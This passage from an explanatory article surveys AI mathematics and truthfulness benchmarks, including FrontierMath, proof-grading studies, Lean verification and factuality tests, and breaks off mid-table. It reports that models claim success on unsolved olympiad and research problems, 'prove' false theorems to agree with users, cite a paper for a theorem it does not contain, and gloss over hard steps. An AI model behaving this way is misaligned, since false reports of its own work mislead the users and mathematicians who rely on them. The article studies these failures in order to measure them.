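| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | corrected |

The jump in score from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 is partly due to a change in the problem set. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If sound mathematics could not have earned the mark on any of those 19, a perfect model could have scored at most 62% on the original set. Gains within each version are safer evidence of progress. On the corrected set, the leading score rose from 88% in June (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*) to 97.6% (OpenAI,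 *GPT-6 Astra*).

The corrected set has 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. Soon afterwards, Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Epoch AI then declared the section saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

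As of summer 2026, models still fell short of full marks on other tests of research mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in the second round of one such test, First Proof. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had obtained new results on ten open problems and had written each argument in Lean. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, so the ten results do not establish a success rate.

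Mint reports that another internal OpenAI model has since solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and then several hundred lesser problems. Mathematicians have had only weeks to examine these results. Even if some turn out to be wrong, the rest would be far more advanced than the word problem about Janet's eggs.

### Are the gains real?

A model can score well from memory if its training text contained the test questions. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for such contamination in three ways. They chose 100 problems for which a large majority of Minerva's sampled answers were correct, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar passages, and read the 250 closest, but found none of the problems. They changed the wording or numbers of 20 problems that the model had solved and saw no clear drop in accuracy. They also discarded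 solutions that closely resembled the official ones, and the majority vote remained about as accurate. This is fair evidence against wholesale memorisation, but 20 rewritten problems are too few to reveal a drop of a few percentage points.

Writing a new test is a stronger check. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, commissioned GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand grade-school problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, though the strongest models' scores dropped little. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

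For GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, researchers at Apple instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed, although the reasoning needed was the same.

Irrelevant information had the larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered one small model's score by about 65 points and that of o1-preview, among the strongest models of the time, by 17.5.

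The Apple researchers took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training text and not reasoning. The result fits that explanation, since a number in a school problem is nearly always there to be used. It also fits a milder explanation, that the models had learned not to expect trick questions. A pupil might subtract the five kiwis for the same reason. Either way, such errors matter in science, where real data include many numbers that have no bearing on the question.

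Tests from 2025 found similar weaknesses in models trained to reason. *MATH-Perturb* altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The first version changed each problem so slightly that the original method still worked, while the second required a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the second version. Another group found that a reasoning model was more than twice as likely to answer a mathematics problem wrongly when the problem included a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. They do show that a model could score highly on a familiar test and still struggle with small variations of it. Testing current models on the same altered problems would show whether this is still true.

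For recent models, the best evidence against memorisation comes from problems that developers have never seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28 than on the 20.

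On FrontierMath Tier 4, two OpenAI models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on those held back, though the held-back problems may have been easier. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems available to OpenAI (18%) and ten of the 20 held back (50%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the less difficult Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI could see, by 52% to 42%. Epoch AI did not consider GPT-5.4 Pro's difference on Tier 4 or on Tiers 1–3 statistically significant.

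Contamination can't plausibly explain scores this high. Claude Fable 5 provides a further check, since it scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 even though its developer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and has no access to the private problems. Astra missed at most one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI had never seen.

However, the scores measure what models can do with help. Epoch AI lets models run Python code and use up to a million tokens while they work on a FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes some earlier runs in which models could also search the web. Galactica and Minerva had none of these aids. A score of 97.6% shows that the model can choose the right calculation and get it done, which is what most users need, but not that it can multiply two long numbers by itself.

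A model that multiplies long numbers without running a program is likely to make mistakes. Schoolbook multiplication of two 10-digit numbers requires 100 single-digit products and many additions. A model that is 99.9% reliable at each product would get all 100 right about 90% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable would do so only about 37% of the time. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Models trained to write long chains of thought can check their own steps and should do much better, but they will probably still make errors when the numbers are long enough. A user who needs an exact product should check that the model ran a program.

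### Has mathematics overtaken factual recall?

Galactica was good at recalling popular equations and bad at solving problems with them. Models may now be better at solving problems than at recalling facts. Astra solved 97.6% of some very hard mathematics problems in September 2026, while GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model released the same month, had a hallucination rate of 54% on a test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The usual explanation is that mathematical answers are easy to check. According to Mint, they are either right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes.

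The hallucination rate and the FrontierMath score cannot be subtracted from each other, because they treat unanswered questions differently. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers it. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 216 wrong and declines 184. Its hallucination rate is 216 out of 400, or 54%, although it got only 21.6% of all the questions wrong. On FrontierMath, submitting nothing scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

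Other figures for OpenAI's models are quite different. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports a factual-error rate of 7.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort, on prompts that OpenAI had made deliberately difficult. OpenAI's table gives Astra a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, but this apparently counts false claims about the model's own abilities. Whether recall looks poor or good depends on whether one cites the 54% or the 4.2%.

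The choice of test matters as much when comparing scores for correct answers. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. Its FrontierMath score is 1.6 points higher than the first and 40.4 points higher than the second. Nobody has shown that these tests are equally hard, so neither difference can be attributed to the model alone. Galactica's scores for equations and high-school mathematics have a similar problem, because guessing can earn marks only on the mathematics test, which is multiple-choice.

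A more serious objection is that the claim of a reversal compares two different kinds of recall. Galactica did well on popular equations but badly on rarer facts, such as which constellation a galaxy cluster lies in, and hard tests of factual knowledge in 2026 are closer to tests of those rarer facts. Given the same popular equations and the same 270 high-school questions, Astra would presumably answer nearly all of both correctly, so the gap would have closed without reversing. Recall of obscure facts was already poor in 2022, and performance in mathematics has changed most since then.

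The decisive difference between mathematics and factual recall is probably that practice in mathematics carries over to new problems. Ease of checking explains less of the gap than it seems to, because many facts are easy to check too. A developer could take a million questions such as "In which year did this chemist die?" from a database, and a program could mark the answers just as it marks the answers to equations. Training on these questions would teach the model a million dates, and could also teach it to decline more often when unsure. But knowing when one chemist died is almost no help in working out when another did, whereas a method that solves one equation will solve many others.

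Software offers a partial comparison, since a program can check code by running tests on it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Astra scores 170 for mathematics, 166 overall and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Automatic checking has evidently not raised scores equally in both subjects. The comparison is limited because developers choose how much effort to put into each subject and tests catch only some of the faults in a program. It also does not cover factual recall, which is still improving. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on the Artificial Analysis test was 8 points higher than that of the model it replaced after a week.

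To test fairly whether models have gone from being better at scientific facts to being better at high-school mathematics, evaluators would give current models and models from 2022 the same new questions of both kinds. No model could use search or code, and all could decline to answer. The two sets of questions would have to be similarly difficult, for instance because similar shares of trained scientists could answer them. This is harder to arrange for facts than for mathematics, since few scientists memorise the melting points of rare compounds. The order would have reversed if the old models did better on the facts and the new ones on the mathematics. If the new models did equally well on both, the claim of a reversal would fail. If they did better on mathematics only when the facts were obscure, the claim would need narrowing.

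A separate experiment is needed to test whether models do better at mathematics because its answers are easy to check. A developer could train one copy of a model on mathematics problems and another on factual questions, all with checkable answers, give both the same amount of training, and then test them on new questions. If easy checking explains the advantage, each copy should improve in its own subject. If the mathematics copy solves more new problems while the other mainly learns to say "I don't know", mathematics has the advantage because its methods carry over better to new problems.

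## Does a correct answer mean the reasoning is correct?

A single correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was correct. Most mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, check only a model's final answer, so a model gets full marks even if it reaches that answer by a wrong method. Models have usually done worse when experts grade whole proofs, though part of that difference may arise because problems that require a proof also tend to be harder.

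### Marking answers and marking arguments

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Dividing the top and bottom by 16 would justify the answer, but crossing out digits does not. The same trick turns 13/34 into 1/4, although 13/34 is about 0.38. For a fraction with the digits a and b on top and b and c below, crossing out b works only when

$$\frac{10a+b}{10b+c} = \frac{a}{c}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c\,(9a+b) = 10ab$$

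A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. There are 360 fractions below 1 in which both numbers have two nonzero digits and the numerator's last digit matches the denominator's first. Crossing out the matching digits gives the correct answer for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The pupil would score 100% on a test of those four, but about 1% on a test of all 360.

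A high score on many new problems suggests that a model's methods usually work. It can't show that any particular solution is sound, which matters to someone who wants to build on that solution. Marking only the final answer also fails for a problem such as "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", because there is no number to compare with an answer key. Somebody has to read the proof and check whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

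### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts mark complete proofs by eleven reasoning models. The proofs were for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires proofs. The researchers began testing within hours of the problems' release, and each model tried every problem four times. Two judges independently scored each proof out of seven, with partial credit for real progress, so a perfect score across the six problems was 42. All four judges had belonged to a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

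The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. It was released after the competition, so its developer could have trained it on published solutions. Among models available beforehand, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 10.3. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 9.1 and 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2 points, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks.

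Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but all but two of the models' attempts included a claim to have solved it. The other two, both by o3, included a statement that the model could not produce a rigorous solution.

The most common errors were faulty or unjustified steps of logic, and some models called a crucial step "trivial" without justifying it. Models also checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern held in general. Such patterns can fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Guessing from small cases often produces a correct final answer without proving it.

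The models' mistakes were rarely arithmetic. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of problem 5, then put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. They also tried replacing the human judges with three language models, but two of them inflated scores by up to 22 times, and the third was biased towards answers from OpenAI's models.

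The same generation of models rivalled top human competitors in contests that require only numerical answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking, because the olympiad problems are also harder. The low scores didn't last, and in July 2025 OpenAI's experimental model earned 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also for full proofs.

### Proofs of false theorems

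A false theorem has no valid proof, so any proof a model offers for one must contain an error. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used this fact to test ten models in *BrokenMath*. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 high-school competitions. GPT-5-mini rewrote each problem as a plausible but false theorem, using the official solution or a verified one. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then improved the wording and removed theorems that were meaningless or too obviously false, leaving 504.

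One of the original problems asks for a proof that a polynomial meeting certain conditions has at least one root that is not a real number. The altered version asks for a proof that all its roots are real. The polynomial x² + 1 refutes the altered theorem, because it meets the conditions in the simplest case and its roots, i and −i, are not real.

An automatic grader sorted the responses into four classes. In the best, the model disproved the false theorem and recovered the original. In two others, it recovered the original without disproving the false theorem, or noticed the falsehood without recovering the original. In the worst, it "proved" the false theorem, which the researchers call sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with a mistaken user. The grader's labels matched human labels on 95% of 250 sampled responses.

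GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false theorems. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. On problems without a numerical answer, GPT-5's rate rose to 38.9%.

A model that can prove a theorem may still accept a false version of it and "prove" that too. GPT-5 did so on 21.5% of the problems whose true versions it had proved, according to a second automatic grader that sometimes misjudges proofs. The rate was higher, 47.7%, on problems whose true versions it could not solve. Special prompts and further training reduced this sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Newer models may do better, since stronger models in the test were generally less sycophantic, though DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most sycophantic despite solving more of the true problems than most.

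### Research problems in 2026

In First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, models try to prove results that mathematicians have proved in their own work but not yet published. Anyone could attempt the first batch of problems in February 2026, and nobody formally graded the solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems and that two of the proofs held up under expert review.

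The organisers ran the second batch themselves and describe it in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call models repeatedly and make them check and revise their work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

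Thirty experts refereed the proofs, two or three per proof, without knowing which system had written each one. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair.

| Problem | What it asked | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Does a certain kind of infinite structure exist? | 3 |
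| 2. Discrete geometry | Prove that √3 is the limiting proportion for a variant of the paper Möbius band | 3 |
| 3. Discrete probability | For which p does a weighted sum of random zeros and ones reach its average with probability at least p? | 1 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Prove a limit on maps between four-dimensional boxes | 0 |
| 5. Random differential equations | Can a heat equation with random noise have more than one equilibrium distribution? | 1 |
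| 6. Lattice theory | Prove that certain weighted trees contain an irreducible vertex | 2 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Can a space built from diagrams of curves always shrink to a point? | 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Does a certain symmetry extend to a larger set? | 0 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Find what certain coefficients count | 3 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Prove a property of algebras built from graphs | 0 |

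At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, though Howlett gives the total as six to seven because some proofs were borderline. A proof could pass without fully solving the problem. On Problem 3, ProofCouncil settled the question only for some values of p, but the referees passed its proof because the mathematics was correct and partly new. The mathematicians who set the problem had not fully answered it either, having proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

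ProofCouncil passed six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness passed five each, and Momus passed one. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of errors in its connection to OpenAI's models, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that problem otherwise.

The referees passed 17 of the 39 submissions, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. A few of the rejected submissions admitted that they were incomplete, but others claimed success. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the result from a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed that theorem to an earlier paper that doesn't contain it. On problem 5, it quoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole proof depended on this distinction. The organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

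Abouzaid and colleagues also report that many solutions gave routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to whether it is correct.

A correct proof can also fail to answer the question. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in problem 4. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the referees' verdicts to test automatic graders, therefore adds a separate check that a proof addresses the assigned problem.

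The four systems cost about $9,100 to run, including $951 for ProofCouncil's rejected attempt at problem 4. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task". Many solutions failed to credit earlier mathematicians.

The third batch, which First Proof (2026) published on 14 October, penalised wrong proofs to give systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. ProofCouncil, by then using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra alone solved seven. Every problem had at least one correct solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Siege left five problems blank, so three of the five proofs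 it submitted were correct.

These results suggest rapid progress, but they are hard to compare with June's because the problems and the scoring both changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate. First Proof states that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before, but this apparently credits it with problem 6, for which it never submitted a solution.

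Astra's score of seven out of ten on First Proof is also well below its 97.6% on the hardest section of FrontierMath, which asks for final answers. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a system with a 97.6% chance of solving each problem would fail three or more out of ten only about once in 700 sets of ten. However, the First Proof problems may be harder. To isolate the effect of marking the reasoning as well as the answer, experts would have to read the working behind Astra's correct FrontierMath answers and count how often it was wrong.

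### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof in Lean shifts much of the referees' work to a computer, which checks every step. Authors can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", so a finished proof must contain none. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for the ten results OpenAI announced in August had none. A reader should also check that the author has not added a missing step as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on.

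The computer does not check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved when Lean was created, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a file mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The theorem then has a one-line proof, since every even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and Lean would correctly accept it. But the theorem would not be Goldbach's conjecture, just as Galactica's Lean statement in 2022 was not Fermat's Last Theorem.

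A person can sometimes check the meaning quickly. In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a July 2026 counterexample, found by an OpenAI model, to a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. A colleague sent him a 12-page account, but Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and ran to 1,076 lines. In less than five minutes, he confirmed that the theorem claimed a counterexample, that it used only definitions from Lean's shared mathematics library, and that the proof compiled. He could do this quickly because he did not have to follow the argument. Many mathematicians use the shared definitions, so a mistake like the one about primes is much less likely to survive there.

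Buzzard had good reason to distrust his own reading. Earlier that month he had missed a false claim in an AI-written exposition of related mathematics, and another AI tool then refuted the claim.

A formal proof can also depend on an assumption that nobody has formalised. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence converted an AI-written counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős into Lean. Its file was correct, but it proved only that the counterexample followed from a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than a hundred pages. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model to produce a correct formal proof of the whole argument from the basic axioms, in 1.2 million lines of code.

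Even a complete formal proof does not guarantee that the accompanying article is correct. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for the August results, people first turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. A manuscript could still contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians still had to judge whether the results mattered.

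### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so by OpenAI's count it fully solved roughly 6% of them. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) had argued that hiding failed attempts exaggerates what models can do, and the figure of 4,000 provides some of that missing context. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

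About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. One of them concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the 199-page paper, none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the shared library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the original problem. Leech and colleagues link to a separate replication of the Lean check. As of 10 October, they knew of nobody who had confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

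Without a formal proof, checking a result depends on people reading the manuscript, and sometimes other manuscripts too. A 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem claims that no algorithm can always determine whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers from the same release, both unconfirmed at the time. An error in either would leave a gap in the proof.

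In the first four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. thezvi adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This fits with the formal checks working, but three cases are weak evidence. Even if errors were equally common with and without Lean, all three would fall in the group without it about one time in five (0.58³ ≈ 0.20). Three out of 722 also doesn't give an error rate, because experts can have read only a small part of the release so far.

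The June refereeing gives a rough estimate of how long a full reading would take. Thirty people spent two days on 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each. If 42% of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, about 420 do not. Checking those at the same pace would take about 640 expert working days, even if none were longer than 12 pages.

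## How do question-and-answer benchmarks measure truthfulness?

Question-and-answer benchmarks measure truthfulness by giving a model a list of questions and marking each answer against an answer key. Mathematics tests work the same way, but a truthfulness benchmark also needs a rule for scoring "I don't know". This rule varies between benchmarks and can change which of two models scores higher. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience cover obscure facts, and the FACTS Leaderboard adds questions about documents and images and questions that require a web search.

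### Questions that attract misconceptions

For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and about half have nine words or fewer.

The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more based on what they had learned, without testing them in advance. Because they chose so many questions that GPT-3 had failed, its score does not measure how often it would be wrong in ordinary use.

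In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence in reply, and a person marks it separately for truth and informativeness. The standard of truth is strict, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false because it is true only for someone who accepts astrology. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest gave the false answer that you get seven years of bad luck.

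GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. With that prompt, 58% of its answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative, so nearly two thirds of its true answers were uninformative. A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question gave answers that were true 94% of the time and both true and informative 87% of the time.

There is also a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. The researchers take a list of true and false answers to each question and calculate the probability P(a) that the model would give to each answer a. With T for the true answers and F for the false ones, the score is

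$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} P(a)}{\sum_{a \in T} P(a) + \sum_{a \in F} P(a)}$$

If the true answers have a total probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.07, the model scores 30%. This method takes little compute and no human has to mark the answers, but it shows only which of the listed answers the model gives a higher probability. None of the models in the 2021 study did significantly better than random guessing. Galactica's 26% also comes from a multiple-choice version, so it isn't comparable with GPT-3's 58% for written answers.

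### Do larger models repeat more myths?

In 2021, larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Lin and colleagues attributed this mainly to imitative falsehoods, which they had expected to be more common in larger models.

Another possible explanation was that the questions had some odd feature of style that large models in particular handled badly. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these altered questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-Neo/J's scores also fell with size, as GPT-3's did, although nobody had selected questions for their effect on GPT-Neo/J. These results are good evidence that the models were repeating myths, though Lin and colleagues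 could not rule out subtler weaknesses connected with the meaning of the questions.

The decline did not hold for all later models. In an appendix to the same paper, newer models did better than the earlier ones, though still much worse than the human. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, and WebGPT, which could search the web. Galactica's score rose with size. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training after pretraining reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts TruthfulQA among the older tests on which models score too high for the results to distinguish the best ones.

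None of this refutes the original explanation. Developers changed how they trained models as well as making them larger, so the later scores do not isolate the effect of size. The 2021 result probably still holds for models trained only to predict text.

TruthfulQA measures little of a model's accuracy in technical science, because it includes only questions on subjects about which many people hold a false belief. Hardly anyone has a false belief about the boiling point of triphosgene, a reagent used in chemical synthesis, so a model that gets it wrong has probably just failed to learn a rare fact. Lin and colleagues warn that a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field, and that the test does not cover long texts.

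A bad score on these benchmarks is more useful than a good one. Nobody should rely on a model for medical writing if it tells people to cough during a heart attack, but avoiding that mistake doesn't show that a model knows cardiology.

### Recalling obscure facts

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test what a model can recall without search. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each with a short answer that an automatic grader can mark quickly. A typical question is how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913; the answer is 200. The questions were hard enough that GPT-4o scored below 50%. The paper leaves open whether a model that improves on such questions also makes fewer errors in long texts.

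People wrote the questions in SimpleQA, and some of them apparently used the same convenient source repeatedly. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when municipalities in Colombia were founded. These make up 2.7% of the test, so learning those dates could raise a model's score by almost three percentage points.

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make SimpleQA Verified. They allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics. They also excluded questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies may use their content, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. Numerical answers have an acceptable range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is correct.

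Cleaning the test made it easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. The makers of such a test can therefore largely choose its difficulty. The score is useful for comparing models, but it does not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro knows 55.6% of the facts in any field.

That score is an F1 score, which combines two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. With c correct answers, w wrong ones and a abstentions, their harmonic mean is

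$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + 2w + a}$$

An abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer does, so it lowers the score less. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) instead reported plain accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% correctly.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, science and technology account for 16% of the questions, or about 160. A score of around 72% on these questions alone would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so it could show only large differences between models.

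*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is closer to technical work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including health and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. In one question, the model must give the higher heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong.

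The instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, reflects this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. With p for the number of partially correct answers,

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - w}{c + p + w + a}$$

A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above that.

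The leaders differed by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index overall, but Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A cheaper model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A scientist choosing a model would therefore do better to use the science results than the overall ranking.

The table adds later results from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, including those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

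| Date | Version | Highest index | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus: 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5: 39% |
| Spring 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 33 | GPT-5.5: 57% |
| About September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra: 44 | Claude Fable 5.1: 67% |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 54 | Claude Fable 5.1: 68% |

The last row is not comparable with the others because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Within version 1, the best index rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year. On all four dates, one model had the most correct answers and a different model had the highest index.

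### The four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard

A model may fail to answer a question from memory but find the answer easily with a search engine, or search well and then misinterpret the page. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes four separate tests, which Google averages into one score.

FACTS Parametric tests recall with 2,104 questions on things that people look up, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training data, so a model that misses a question has probably seen the fact but not retained it. Google kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all failed to answer. Three people then checked each question and its answer.

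In FACTS Search, every model answers 1,884 questions using the same search engine. Many questions require several steps. For example, one gives a drug's database number and asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted that drug a special status for rare-disease treatments. The model must first identify the drug and then look up the decision.

FACTS Grounding tests faithfulness by giving a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asking for a long answer based only on that document. In one example, the user wants a summary of the complications found in a study of pregnancies in women over 40. Scientists make similar requests of models, but Google told the task writers to avoid tasks that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. The test therefore leaves out much of what makes a technical paper hard to summarise.

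FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images, including charts and photographs. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model placed a South American butterfly in the genus *Thymelicus* and gave several reasons, but the butterfly was a *Racta*, so the answer failed both requirements.

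The table shows some of the results from December 2025, as percentages.

| Model | Recall | Search | Grounding | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
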